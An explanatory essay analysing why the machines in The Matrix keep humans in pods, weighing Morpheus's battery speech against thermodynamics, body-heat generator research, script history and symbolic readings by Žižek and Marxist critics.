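# Why the machines in The Matrix keep humans alive, and whether a real AI would

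## What does the film say the machines do with people?

*The Matrix* is a 1999 science fiction film that Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed. Most of its characters believe they live in 1999, but the real year is closer to 2199. Intelligent machines have won a war against humanity and keep billions of people asleep in pods, wired to a computer that runs a shared simulation of ordinary life. Early in the film, a character explains that the machines use people as a source of energy. Many viewers have found that hard to believe and have proposed other motives. Two sequels, *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions*, followed in 2003, along with *The Animatrix*, a set of animated shorts that includes a history of the war. A fourth film came out in 2021.

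### The story

Thomas Anderson writes software by day and breaks into computers by night under the name Neo. He senses that something is wrong with the world, and a hacker called Trinity brings him to Morpheus, who offers to show him what it is. Neo accepts by swallowing a red pill. He wakes up in a pod of red fluid with cables running into his body and countless other pods around him. A machine finds him awake, unplugs him and flushes him down a waste chute. Morpheus's crew pulls him out and takes him aboard their hovercraft.

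Neo has just left the Matrix, a simulation of life at the end of the twentieth century. Anyone who dies there also dies in reality. Morpheus and his crew hack into the Matrix to find people and free them. They belong to a small resistance based in Zion, the last human city, which lies deep underground where the earth is still warm. Their opponents are the Agents, programs that police the Matrix in human form. One Agent, Smith, speaks at length about what he thinks of humans. In the scene reproduced in *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, he marvels at the "billions of people" living out their lives in the Matrix without knowing it.

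In the second half of the film, Smith captures Morpheus and tries to extract the access codes to Zion's main computer so that the machines can destroy the city. Neo rescues Morpheus, dies, revives, and finds that he can now rewrite the Matrix at will. The machines maintain billions of captives at great effort, but they hunt down free humans and throw away a captive who wakes up, so whatever they want from people must come from sleeping ones.

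### Morpheus's speech

Morpheus gives the explanation shortly after the rescue. In the published transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, he admits that the rebels have only "bits and pieces of information". He says they do know that early in the twenty-first century humanity celebrated the creation of an artificial intelligence, a single mind that then produced a whole race of machines. A war followed. Nobody knows which side started it, but it was humans who "scorched the sky", believing that the machines, which ran on solar power at the time, could not survive without the sun.

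The machines survived anyway. Morpheus explains that a human body generates more bioelectricity (the small voltages that nerves and muscles produce) than a 120-volt battery, and more than 25,000 BTUs of body heat. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is roughly the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce that much heat, so the figure could cover an hour or several days. Physics counts against the idea that bodies could power a civilisation at any plausible rate.

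Morpheus says the machines get "all the energy they would ever need" from human bodies combined with "a form of fusion", so even in his account people are one part of the energy supply. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Morpheus does not explain what form of fusion the machines use or how much of their energy it supplies. Syfy, the television channel, calls the mention of fusion "almost a throwaway" on its website and takes the images of endless power plants as the real message, which is a fair description of how the scene plays.

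Morpheus says that humans are no longer born and that the machines grow them in endless fields. He refused to believe this for a long time, until he saw the fields himself and watched the machines liquefy the dead and feed them through tubes to the living. He then gives the purpose of the simulation as "control". The machines built the dream world to keep people docile while turning each of them into "this", and at that word he holds up a battery to Neo, according to the stage direction in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*. This is the battery premise, the claim that the machines keep humans as a source of energy. It also appears in the rebels' slang. When Switch, one of the crew, first meets Neo, she calls him "coppertop", after a brand of battery.

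Quotations of the speech vary. On a physics forum, in *Using humans as batteries*, the user tragedienne quotes Morpheus as calling humans an "easily renewable and completely recyclable" energy source. Neither Scraps from the Loft nor Library of Social Science has that line. It probably comes from a version of the script, though the user gives no source. The difference is small but changes the emphasis. In the film, Morpheus describes the feeding of the dead to the living as a horror he witnessed, while the forum version presents recycling as an advantage of human fuel and mentions it right after body heat, where the film mentions fusion. Anyone who knows the speech from the forum version could easily think that bodies were the machines' whole energy supply.

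### How far to trust Morpheus

Morpheus speaks confidently, and the scene is staged to make the audience believe him, but he has three quite different grounds for what he says.

Morpheus gives eyewitness testimony about the fields, the pods and the treatment of the dead, and Neo's own awakening confirms the pods. He must have learned the history from others. He tells Neo that when the Matrix was first built, a man born inside it gained the power to change it, freed the first rebels and taught them the truth. So the tradition goes back at least partly to someone born in captivity. Morpheus repeats only one of that man's lessons, that humanity will never be free while the Matrix exists, and it has nothing to do with electricity.

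Morpheus seems to have inferred the purpose of the pods, which is the most important part of his account. He stood in front of the fields and "came to realize the obviousness of the truth". But seeing bodies attached to cables would not have shown him what the cables carried. Power could have been flowing out, or the results of computation if the machines were using the brains instead of the body heat, and the two arrangements might have looked the same from where he stood. He also gives this speech to Neo in the Construct, the rebels' own simulation program, so the ruined landscape around them is an illustration that the rebels prepared.

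Morpheus's record elsewhere is mixed. Textual Variations' *A Deleted 'Matrix' Subplot Directly Contradicts Its Sequels* describes a scene that the Wachowskis shot and then cut. In it, Neo learns that he is the sixth person Morpheus has taken for "the One", the saviour promised by a prophecy, and that the other five, under Morpheus's influence, died fighting Agents. The scene is weak evidence against his account of the power plant, because it was cut and concerns a different claim. *The Matrix Reloaded* gives a stronger reason to doubt him. The Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, tells Neo that several Ones came before him and that the machines have destroyed Zion before, leaving each One to found it again. If that is true, the rebels' history is missing whole cycles of destruction, and Morpheus's estimate of the year may be badly off.

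None of this shows that Morpheus is wrong about energy. In *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, software security specialist David A. Wheeler (2017) raises the possibility, among other explanations, that Morpheus does not know the truth or that the premise is a plot hole. But the premise does not rest on Morpheus alone. As Syfy points out, the narration of *The Animatrix* gives the same motive, describing the bioelectric, thermal and kinetic energy of the human body as a "readily available power supply". The Wachowskis evidently meant audiences to accept that the machines draw power from people, but it remains unclear whether they need to.

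### The Architect's reply

The Architect is the only machine who addresses that point directly. Fandom's *Architect* summarises the choice he offers Neo. If Neo preserves the Matrix, Zion still falls, but humanity survives and he may start a new Zion. If he refuses, the Matrix and Zion are both destroyed and the human species ends. Neo thinks this is a bluff and objects that the machines would never let that happen because they need humans for power. The Architect answers, in Movie Mistakes' wording, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept." He then returns to whether Neo is ready to bear responsibility for everyone's death.

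In his reply, the Architect does not deny that the machines use people for power, though he could easily have done so. His talk of "levels" suggests that losing people would hurt the machines, but he denies that it would be fatal.

The Architect's line is consistent with the first film. Morpheus says that people and fusion together gave the machines plenty of power, not that the machines would die without people. Without people they would still have fusion, and the Architect describes a civilisation living on less. A complaint on the fan-written wiki page TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Matrix Reloaded* is that the line arrives without preparation and effectively contradicts the first film, because it means the machines never needed humans for power at all, but this reads too much into both films.

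A better reason for doubt is that the Architect is negotiating. He wants Neo to take the first option, so if the machines did depend on their captives, he would have good reason to hide it. The exchange doesn't settle whether they do. Still, people in this story have been wrong about the machines' needs before. They scorched the sky because they were sure the machines could not live without the sun, and Neo reasons the same way when he objects that the machines cannot live without humans.

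### Three questions and four motives

Viewers tend to argue about the film without settling anything because they treat three questions as one: why the machines keep human bodies alive, why they keep human minds occupied, and whether they hate us.

"Control" explains why the machines run the simulation, which keeps prisoners from noticing the prison, but not why they want prisoners at all. The simulation's design also serves to manage people. According to the fan guide The Matrix 101, the Architect explains that earlier versions failed, and that over 99 percent of people accepted the simulation once they had a choice about it, if only at an unconscious level. The battery premise is a poor explanation for the simulation. Someone who replied to tragedienne pointed out that the brain burns a great deal of the body's energy, so a sensible operator of human batteries would keep them comatose.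 Smith plainly feels something like hatred for humans, but that need not be why the machines keep them.

On the question of why people are alive at all, there are four main candidates:

- Energy: human bodies supply the machines with power, as Morpheus says.
- Computation: human brains do processing work for the machines, an alternative known here as the processor premise, which a popular story traces to an early script.
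- Contempt: the machines despise humanity, as Smith does, and captivity is what they think it deserves.
- Preservation: the machines are keeping the species from dying out on a ruined planet, which is the humane-zoo reading.

Wheeler combines two of these. He starts from a rule that a character states in *The Matrix Revolutions*, that the machines delete any program without a purpose. He supposes that the rule came to cover humans after the war. Generating power, however inefficiently, would then give every human a purpose and let the machines avoid a genocide that might have split them into warring factions. Wheeler offers this as a way to rescue the plot and admits that the Wachowskis may not have intended it.

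His proposal depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to something else. Suppose two neighbours each keep a hen, one for the eggs and the other out of fondness for the hen. Both buy feed and mend the fence against foxes, so their behaviour looks the same. If the hens stop laying, only the second neighbour still has a reason to keep the hen alive, because for that neighbour it is a final goal, while for the first it was only a means to getting eggs.

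If the machines keep people for energy or computation, they have reason to protect them only until they find a better source of power or processing. A machine that wants to preserve people might value human life in itself. Or, as in Wheeler's version, it might tolerate human life to keep the peace with other machines that value it, in which case its protection would also be conditional. Contempt alone doesn't explain the pods, since despising people is not a reason to feed them. The machines would also need a wish that dead humans could not satisfy, such as a wish to see humans punished.

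In his reply, the Architect is willing to let every human die and accept a poorer existence afterwards, which is roughly how someone who keeps a hen for its eggs talks about the hen. This counts against the idea that keeping humans alive is what the machines want most, but it isn't proof. He may be bluffing, and even someone who values a thing for its own sake will sometimes give it up when keeping it would mean losing too much else.

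## Could human bodies power the machines?

If the physics outside the Matrix is anything like ours, the machines would use far more energy feeding people than they could recover from them. A human body gives off energy all day, and a machine could collect some of it. But that energy comes from food and leaves the body as low-temperature heat, which is hard to turn into anything useful.

### Heat and volts

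Morpheus gives two figures for the human body, and the one for heat is at least meaningful. That figure, 25,000 BTU, is about 26 million joules, or a little over 7 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in three or four hours. Whether that is a lot depends on how long the body takes to release it. Power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts, or joules per second.

A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, so releasing 25,000 BTU takes about three days. If Morpheus meant 25,000 BTU a day, each person would have to burn about 6,300 kilocalories (the "calories" on food labels) daily. Professional cyclists can burn that much a day during a long stage race, but people asleep in pods would not. If he meant 25,000 BTU an hour, each person would have to give off over 7,000 watts, as much as several fan heaters.

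Someone who answered tragedienne on the physics forum put the real range at 300 to 2,000 BTU an hour, or about 90 to 590 watts, depending on activity. Captives who never move would be at or below the bottom of that range. In the Syfy article *Humans as batteries, as in The Matrix... probably not gonna happen*, Ward estimates that a 185-pound person at rest burns 56 kilocalories an hour, or about 65 watts. So 100 watts per captive is slightly too high.

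The comparison with "a 120-volt battery" doesn't show how much energy a body could supply, because voltage is only the energy carried by each unit of electric charge. The total also depends on how much charge flows, just as the energy of a waterfall depends on the amount of water as well as the height of the drop. A 12-volt car battery can start an engine, while the spark from a doorknob on a dry day can reach several thousand volts but carries only a few thousandths of a joule.

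A human nerve cell maintains about 0.07 volts across its outer membrane. An electric eel reaches hundreds of volts because the small voltages of thousands of cells in a row add up. Perhaps the machines could wire up human cells in the same way and exceed the voltage of a 120-volt battery, but voltage alone doesn't determine how much energy they would get. Cells burn food to maintain their voltages, and that energy ends up as body heat, so adding bioelectricity to body heat counts the same energy twice.

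### The Carnot limit

Heat can do useful work only while it flows from something warm to something colder. An engine between the two takes in heat from the warm side, turns part of it into work, such as generating electricity, and must release the rest to the cold side. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the largest share of the heat any engine can turn into work, called the Carnot limit, depends only on the two temperatures.

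It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy never decreases. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out. When an amount of heat Q flows out of something at temperature T, it carries away entropy Q/T. Suppose an engine takes heat Q₁ from a body at temperature T₁ and releases heat Q₂ into surroundings at temperature T₂. The body loses entropy Q₁/T₁ and the surroundings gain Q₂/T₂. Since the total can't decrease, Q₂/T₂ has to be at least as large as Q₁/T₁, which means that the engine must throw away at least Q₁ × T₂/T₁ as waste heat. Only what remains can become work:

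work ≤ Q₁ × (1 − T₂/T₁)

The expression in brackets is the Carnot limit. The temperatures have to be in kelvins, which count from absolute zero, so a body at 37°C is at 310 K and a room at 20°C is at 293 K. The limit is therefore 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5 percent. A perfect engine in that room could extract about 5.5 watts from a captive's 100 watts, enough for a small LED bulb.

Colder surroundings help, and the film's Earth may well be very cold, since its last human city lies deep underground for warmth. Science fiction writer Mike Brotherton (2009) wonders why a planet without sunlight hasn't frozen over completely. The film does not say how many billions of people the machines hold captive, so the last column assumes 8 billion, roughly today's world population.

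| Temperature outside the pods | Carnot limit | Most work from one captive | Most work from 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 5.5% | 5.5 watts | 44 gigawatts |
| 0°C | 12% | 12 watts | 95 gigawatts |
| −50°C | 28% | 28 watts | 224 gigawatts |

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Cold surroundings increase the share of the captives' heat that can become work, but to benefit, the machines would have to insulate the pods so well that heat could escape only through the engines. Otherwise the captives would cool down, and their bodies would burn more food to stay warm until they died. Even with good insulation, the 800 gigawatts of heat would still have to come from food.

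The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That averages about 3,260 gigawatts. All of humanity, attached to ideal heat engines in a 20°C room, would supply a little over 1 percent of it, and the machines would need about 600 billion people to supply it all. A commenter on Brotherton's post estimated that 100 billion captives would produce 10,000 gigawatts, but that figure counts all of their heat. The Carnot limit at 20°C would reduce it to about 550 gigawatts.

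Computers are a better comparison for a civilisation of machines. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. In a 20°C room, 8 billion people could not have powered the data centres of 2025, but on a planet at −50°C they could have powered them four times over. The machines in the film presumably need much more power than those data centres, because they run a detailed simulation for billions of minds, a fleet of flying robots and a city of their own.

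### Real body-heat generators

Engineers have built devices that generate electricity from body heat, but so far they fall far short of the Carnot limit. Most are thermoelectric generators, solid materials that produce a voltage when one side is warmer than the other. The review *Principle and Applications of Thermoelectric Generators* describes a flexible one with a copper foam heatsink, which sheds heat into the air. On a test plate at 37°C in a 25°C room, it produced 39 millionths of a watt. Outdoors at night, it produced 2.8 thousandths of a watt on a walker's forehead and 8.5 thousandths on a cyclist, because the moving air cooled its outer side.

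*Advancing Wearable Technologies with Hydrogels* describes a better device, which yields 44 millionths of a watt per square centimetre of skin in still air and 156.5 with a breeze. An adult has about 1.8 square metres of skin, so a full bodysuit would deliver about 0.8 watts in still air, and 8 billion suits would deliver about 6 gigawatts. This is a rough extrapolation from small patches, and the wearer might have trouble staying cool.

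Some demonstrations look more impressive than they are. *Advances in Wearable Thermoelectric Devices* describes an oven glove that lights up a set of LEDs, but the heat comes from a hot bottle, which provides a much larger temperature difference than skin could. *The Effect of Area Density of Polysilicon Thermocouples on Thermoelectric Performance* attributes the low output of wearable generators to their small size and a temperature difference of less than 10 degrees. The machines could improve on both, because they have room for large generators and could cool the outside of every pod, but they would still be subject to the limits in the table.

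The Carnot limit applies only to heat, so the machines might look for energy that the body has not yet turned into heat. The narration of *The Animatrix* mentions kinetic energy, and small generators can run on the movements of a walking person, but the captives don't walk. A biofuel cell, which makes electricity directly from chemicals in sweat or blood, is more promising. *Advancing Wearable Technologies with Hydrogels* gives its output as 1 to 5 thousandths of a watt per square centimetre, many times more than that of the body-heat devices.

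But the body makes those chemicals from its food and needs many of them itself. According to the science magazine Mètode, people whose energy was drawn out with electrodes would collapse, because they would have none left to keep their hearts beating. The only energy the machines could take without harming the body is waste heat, which it has to get rid of anyway.

### Where the food comes from

Over time, a captive can't give off more energy than the machines put in as food. Nearly all the energy a body spends on staying alive comes out again as heat, though the machines can no longer do much with it. Ward therefore goes too far in concluding from the limit on output that all of this energy is lost to the machines.

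A captive would need roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day to give off 100 watts of heat. If the machines feed this to a person, they get back at most 5.5 watts of electricity in a 20°C room. If they dry the food and burn it in a power station, they can make steam at around 550°C, and for that temperature the same formula gives a limit of 64 percent. Real steam plants turn roughly a third of their fuel's heat into electricity, so the machines would get about 33 watts. That is six times as much power as they would get from the person, even though the comparison is between an ordinary power station and a perfect body-heat engine. Ward advises the machines to let humanity die off and burn "the liquefied cheeseburgers" they were going to feed us. With surroundings at −50°C, the perfect engine would produce almost as much as the power station, but no real engine reaches its Carnot limit.

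Growing the food makes matters much worse. Humans have to eat other organisms, and much of the energy is lost along the way, according to Mètode. Under a black sky, crops would need lamps. Even if crops turned an optimistic 5 percent of the lamps' electricity into edible calories, feeding each captive would take 2,000 watts. Feeding eight billion would take 16,000 gigawatts, about five times the world's electricity use in 2025, and the machines would get back 44 gigawatts.

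One of Brotherton's readers objects that some plant-like things grow in complete darkness. Mushrooms do, but they live on material that plants made earlier. Some deep-sea bacteria don't depend on light because they get their energy from chemicals that seep out of the sea floor. The machines could feed people on those bacteria, but they could also use that chemical energy directly.

This makes it harder to explain why the Architect hints that the machines would be worse off without people. On these figures, they would have more power if humanity died, because they could stop feeding people. Either he has some other loss in mind, or physics works differently in the film.

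### Feeding the dead to the living

Morpheus says the machines feed the dead to the living. If the captives could live on one another, the machines would need no crops. In *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, the archaeologist Cole (2017) examined whether prehistoric people ate each other for nutrition. Using chemical analyses of four adult men with an average weight of 66 kilograms, he estimated that a whole body contains 143,771 kilocalories. The muscles account for only 32,376 of them, and much of the rest is in fat and bone.

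The machines liquefy the dead, so it's fair to use the figure for the whole body. Cole assumes that a man needs 2,400 kilocalories a day. At that rate, one body would feed one person for 60 days. Ward's estimate for a person at rest is lower, and would make the body last about 15 weeks.

A captive who lived to 70 on Cole's ration would eat more than 400 bodies but supply only one. If there were no other food, everyone would eat about a sixtieth of a person each day, and the population would halve roughly every six weeks. Starting from 8 billion, only one captive would be left in less than four years. Brotherton makes the same objection without the numbers, pointing out that if the population is to stay level, each person can eat only one other in a lifetime. Cole cites an older paper by Stanley Garn and Walter Block, who doubted that cannibalism had much nutritional value unless a group could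 eat as many people in a year as it had members. The captives would have to eat six times that many.

Morpheus doesn't claim that the captives eat only the dead, though. If they have other food, one body per lifetime supplies about 0.2 percent of a captive's calories, and the machines may be recycling the dead to save protein and minerals. That would be feasible, but it wouldn't add to their power supply.

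Cole suspects that prehistoric cannibals often had social reasons, such as rivalry between groups, because hunting people was such a poor way to get food. A cow has about eleven times as many calories in its muscles as a man and is less dangerous to hunt. People who doubt Morpheus's explanation reason similarly, looking for another motive because the supposed benefit is so small.

In one sense a person would make a decent battery, because the human body stores a lot of energy for its weight. Brotherton thinks it doesn't store much, but Cole's figure of 143,771 kilocalories is equal to 167 kilowatt-hours, about ten times as much per kilogram as a lithium-ion battery holds. The machines could release that energy quickly only by burning the body, which they could do only once. If they burned all 8 billion captives in power stations that turned a third of the heat into electricity, they would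 get about 445 terawatt-hours, ignoring the energy needed to dry the bodies first. That is enough to run the data centres of 2025 for eleven months.

### Other sources of power

Morpheus himself mentions an alternative power source, "a form of fusion." Brotherton suspects it was added to fix the plot after somebody noticed that people can't live on corpses alone. Fusion doesn't solve the problem, because machines with enough fusion power to grow food for billions of people would get more energy by using that power directly.

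The machines could also use heat from underground. About 47,000 gigawatts of heat flow out of the Earth's interior, nearly sixty times as much as 8 billion bodies give off. Most of it is too thinly spread to be worth collecting, but an engine drawing heat from rock at 200°C could turn up to 38 percent of that heat into work (the Carnot limit). One of Brotherton's readers points out that the machines can evidently drill deep enough, since they drill down to Zion. Ward suggests nuclear power, or towers that reach above the clouds to collect sunlight. Mètode recommends solar panels, but the scorched sky would block their sunlight unless the machines put them on towers like Ward's.

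Data centre operators today face a small version of this choice. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), they have made conditional agreements to buy electricity from planned small nuclear reactors with a total output of 45 gigawatts. That is almost exactly the most that 8 billion human bodies could deliver in a 20°C room.

Even if the machines insisted on living bodies, they wouldn't need human ones. Brotherton's readers suggest cows, or shapeless blobs bred for the purpose. A cow's temperature is close to ours, so the machines would still lose energy on it, but they could do without the simulation, the Agents and the war against Zion.

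Body heat makes more sense as a by-product. If the machines keep people alive for some other reason, they have to feed them anyway, and it would be sensible to recover a few percent of the food's energy as electricity, much as some towns heat homes with waste heat from a data centre. Wheeler's proposal, in which generating power gives humans a nominal purpose, only needs something like this. Morpheus could then have seen real power cables leaving the pods and mistaken this small recovery of energy for the reason the pods exist.

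### Did Morpheus go to school in the Matrix?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, defends Morpheus by questioning where the audience learned its physics. He does this in a short parody of the scene in his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The user jarofghosts (2013) reposted the parody on a code-sharing site under the title *The Matrix*.

In the parody, Neo interrupts when Morpheus gets to the liquefied dead. He points out that power plants become less efficient as their turbines run at lower temperatures, which is Carnot's result, and that the machines would do better to burn the food in a furnace. Morpheus asks where he heard about the laws of thermodynamics. Neo replies that anyone who has taken a science class in high school knows them. Morpheus asks where he went to high school, and Neo admits that it was in the Matrix. "The machines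 tell elegant lies," says Morpheus. When Neo asks for a real physics textbook, Morpheus tells him that there isn't one, because the universe doesn't run on mathematics.

The joke works because the objection depends on physics that Neo learned inside the simulation. If the machines invented the laws of thermodynamics, nobody who grew up in a pod can use those laws, or any of the calculations above, to show that human batteries are impossible.

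The idea that the Matrix teaches false physics creates problems of its own, however. Morpheus grew up in the Matrix too, so his figures for volts and BTUs would come from the same false textbooks and be unreliable. The real world shown in the film also seems familiar, since people there get cold and hungry, and the machines suffered when they lost the sun. If energy can come from nothing outside the Matrix, it's hard to see why the machines were ever short of it. They would need captives only if human bodies broke the laws of physics and nothing else did.

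A more modest defence is that Morpheus is simplifying. One of Brotherton's readers suggests that Morpheus makes up the battery story for a nervous new recruit who knows about computers but not much about science. This explanation requires no change to the laws of physics, but it abandons the battery premise and so leaves the machines without a motive for keeping humans alive.

### The battery as a symbol

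In *Ideology Reloaded*, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls the idea that the machines keep humans only for energy "meaningless", since they could easily have found a more reliable source that didn't require a virtual world for millions of people. He says the only consistent answer is that the Matrix feeds on human *jouissance*, the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's term for an enjoyment so intense that it goes beyond pleasure and can be painful.

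For Žižek, the Matrix stands for what Lacan called the "big Other", the network of language, rules and expectations that structures people's lives and seems to control them. Such a network can't run without people. A currency, for example, has value only as long as people want it. Unlike a power station, then, the big Other needs a constant supply of human desire.

Žižek returned to the argument in The Philosophical Salon, in a review of the fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections*. There he applies it to capital, which he says would disappear if all people did, while a mountain would remain. He therefore thinks the film is right that the machines need humans, though at the level of "libidinal economy", meaning the circulation of desire. The film gives him some support. The Analyst, who now manages the Matrix, gets more energy out of people by playing on their fears and desires, and by keeping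 Neo and Trinity close together without letting them touch. This would be of little use if the machines only harvested body heat, because agitated people give off more heat but need more food to do it, and the share that the machines can recover stays the same. Žižek admits at the end of the review that he wrote it without seeing the film, so the support is second-hand.

His reading explains why the captives have to be awake inside the simulation, wanting things and worrying about them, which the battery premise explains badly. But he goes too far in calling it the only consistent answer. He rules out energy and then moves straight to enjoyment, although the machines could have other uses for people, such as computation. He also turns the machines into an economy, which would end if everyone died, whereas machines with fusion reactors could carry on.

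Martin Danahay, a professor of English, and David Rieder, then a doctoral student, interpreted the film through Karl Marx in an essay for the collection *The Matrix and Philosophy*. In the University of Texas at Arlington's *Pop Culture meets philosophy*, Danahay says that the film comes closest to depicting Marx's ideas when Morpheus holds up the battery. Humans must produce electricity for the machines that enslave them, just as Marx's workers must produce surplus value, the value beyond their wages that their employer keeps. On this reading, a "coppertop" is a worker who hasn't noticed that he is being used up. Danahay adds that the rebels free Morpheus from an office and Neo from a white-collar job.

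Senses of Cinema has a similar reading, in which the machines' power stands for value and comes from the human mind. In this reading, the simulation's purpose is to keep people's minds working so that they stay productive.

Danahay and Rieder's Marxist reading is convincing as an account of how the film feels. Neo's cubicle and his pod look like two versions of the same life. But the comparison fails on the point that matters most to Marx, which is that employers exploit a worker because he produces more than he costs. A captive in a 20°C room consumes at least eighteen times as much energy as he produces, so the machines would lose energy by keeping him. The comparison works only if Morpheus is right that the machines gain more energy than they use.

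Brotherton has a simpler explanation for the premise. He guesses that someone involved in the film liked the image of Morpheus holding up a battery too much to give it up, or that the battery was product placement.

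## Did the script first use brains instead of batteries?

The script may have first used brains instead of batteries, but the evidence is thin. In a popular story, the Wachowskis supposedly wrote a script in which the machines use human brains as computers (the processor premise), then switched to batteries because somebody thought audiences in 1999 would be confused. The story appeals to people because it blames studio executives for the film's worst physics.

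### One story in several versions

The entertainment site Game Rant states as fact that the Wachowskis said they planned for the machines to turn humanity into a neural network. A neural network is a large number of simple units, such as brain cells, that compute by passing signals to one another. Game Rant doesn't cite where or when they said this. It reports only a rumour about why the plan changed, which is that the studio thought a neural network would confuse people.

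Other versions differ in the details. Tropedia, a fan-written wiki, blames the studio without giving a reason. A user on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI safety, writes in *lana wachowski is doing a new matrix movie* that "they" worried the idea would be too complicated to come across "viscerally". "They" could be the studio or the Wachowskis. In other retellings, the reason is that test audiences couldn't follow the idea, or that computers were still too new.

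The versions also differ on what the brains were for. In Tropedia's version, the network was going to be the Matrix, so people's brains would run the simulation they live in. That isn't much of a motive unless the network also did other work, because the machines would be keeping people alive to run a simulation that exists to keep them quiet. In the LessWrong user's version, the machines use people for a kind of computation that humans are uniquely good at, which would at least give the machines a reason to want humans.

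People garble true stories too, so these disagreements don't prove the story false. But if every version came from one interview, they would probably agree on who changed the script.

The test audiences are the easiest explanation to rule out. Textual Variations quotes the film's editor, Zach Staenberg, who remembers that after a successful test screening, the studio executives' only note was to cut five to ten minutes. The team cut five and a half, and the executives never looked at the result. To replace brains with batteries at that stage, the Wachowskis would have had to reshoot Morpheus's speech and probably the scene in which Switch calls Neo "coppertop". If they changed the machines' motive, they almost certainly did it before filming.

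It's more plausible that the studio objected at the script stage. In Looper's *The Untold Truth Of The Matrix*, the Wachowskis' manager, Lawrence Mattis, recalls that "nobody got" the script when he first sent it out in 1994. He says Warner Bros. bought it partly because of its relationship with the Wachowskis and partly because "they thought something was there". Executives who didn't understand the script might well have asked for a simpler explanation of the pods. But Mattis is talking about the whole script and doesn't mention processors.

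### What the Wachowskis are supposed to have said

Screen Rant, another entertainment site, makes the most specific claim about what the Wachowskis said. It reports that they revealed in the DVD commentary for *The Ultimate Matrix Collection*, a box set of the films, that they "originally had a different idea" about the machines' purpose.

The quotation doesn't identify the different idea. Right after it, Screen Rant discusses "Goliath", a short story by the British fantasy writer Neil Gaiman in which the machines use people as processors. Screen Rant says the Wachowskis never confirmed Gaiman's explanation, though the order of the article makes it easy to assume that this was the idea they meant.

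It's also doubtful that the Wachowskis recorded a commentary. The box set has one commentary by the philosophers Cornel West and Ken Wilber and another by three film critics. GameSpot's *The Matrix: 37 Things You Didn't Know About The Original Sci-Fi Classic*, which collects facts from the commentary and making-of features, cites visual effects supervisor John Gaeta and Carrie-Anne Moss, who plays Trinity. Perhaps one of these people described the Wachowskis' earlier plans, or the remark comes from elsewhere in the set. The remark is weak evidence without the speaker's name and the rest of the sentence.

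The Wachowskis took questions from viewers in an online chat in November 1999, after people had been complaining about the batteries for months. If they mentioned processors in that chat, it would be far better evidence than a retelling two decades later, but neither Screen Rant nor Game Rant quotes the chat.

There is much better evidence for another change to the script than for the supposed change from brains to batteries, which has no named witness. In an early draft, Switch was a woman inside the Matrix and a man outside it. SlashFilm's *The Meaning Of The Matrix Was Much More Direct In Early Drafts* quotes Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo, as remembering a draft in which a character's sex differed between the two worlds. He thinks the studio "wasn't ready for that version". Mahirova (2021) reports in *The original The Matrix script included a trans character* that Lilly Wachowski, who co-wrote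 the film, also described the change to the BBC.

The change to Switch also undermines Game Rant's reason for doubting the rumour about the studio. Game Rant argues that executives who accepted the film as a hidden allegory of being transgender, which it considers a harder concept, are unlikely to have objected to a neural network. But if Reeves is right, the studio did object to the most explicit part of that allegory. So it was apparently willing to interfere with the script, although that doesn't show that it changed what the pods were for.

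Lana Wachowski could have brought back an abandoned idea in the fourth film, which she directed without her sister. Instead she made energy central to the plot. According to Screen Rant, the machines even fight a civil war over a power shortage. This suggests that she was not eager to restore the idea of using brains as processors. But the machines could use people for both power and computation, and a film from 2021 can't show what a script contained in the 1990s, so Screen Rant is wrong to conclude that the plot disproves every other theory of the machines' purpose.

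### The drafts

WhatCulture's *The Matrix: 20 Things You Didn't Know* reports that the script went through 14 drafts over five and a half years, so the machines' motive could have changed along the way. The changes it lists include a crew member called Cable, a reference to the Marvel superhero, and a rude gesture Neo makes at Smith after coming back to life.

The last version of the script appeared in *The Art of the Matrix* in December 2000 and, according to The Matrix 101, in a cheaper paperback with notes and a foreword by the novelist William Gibson. Spencer Lamm, who edited the first book, writes that the crew filmed "everything" in the script. Textual Variations compared this script with the finished film and found an almost exact match, apart from some trimming and the deleted scenes about Morpheus's five earlier candidates for the One. So the battery speech was already in the script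 when the Wachowskis began filming.

Other quotations from the script also point to batteries. In *Why do the machines need humans?* (2009), the screenwriter John August quotes Morpheus's line about the 120-volt battery from page 50 of a script. The "completely recyclable" line that tragedienne quoted may come from a draft too. If so, at least one version emphasized the battery premise more than the film does. But neither quotation is dated, so we can't tell from them what the earliest drafts contained.

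The Cyberpunk Information Database, a fan site, links to a 1996 draft that has circulated online and says it "changed a bit" before filming. That wording suggests the machines didn't have a completely different reason for keeping people alive in the draft, but the note is casual, and its writer may not have compared the two versions closely.

If the Wachowskis started with brains and moved to batteries, the brains are most likely to be in the first draft, from 1994. At least one copy must survive, because Textual Variations has written a follow-up article about it. According to its title, Neo was originally in high school. A few lines of Morpheus explaining the brains would be enough to confirm the story, and fans who believe it would have every reason to post them. Yet Game Rant and Screen Rant don't quote any draft. Some fans maintain that the Wachowskis always intended batteries, but they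 also need the early drafts to prove it.

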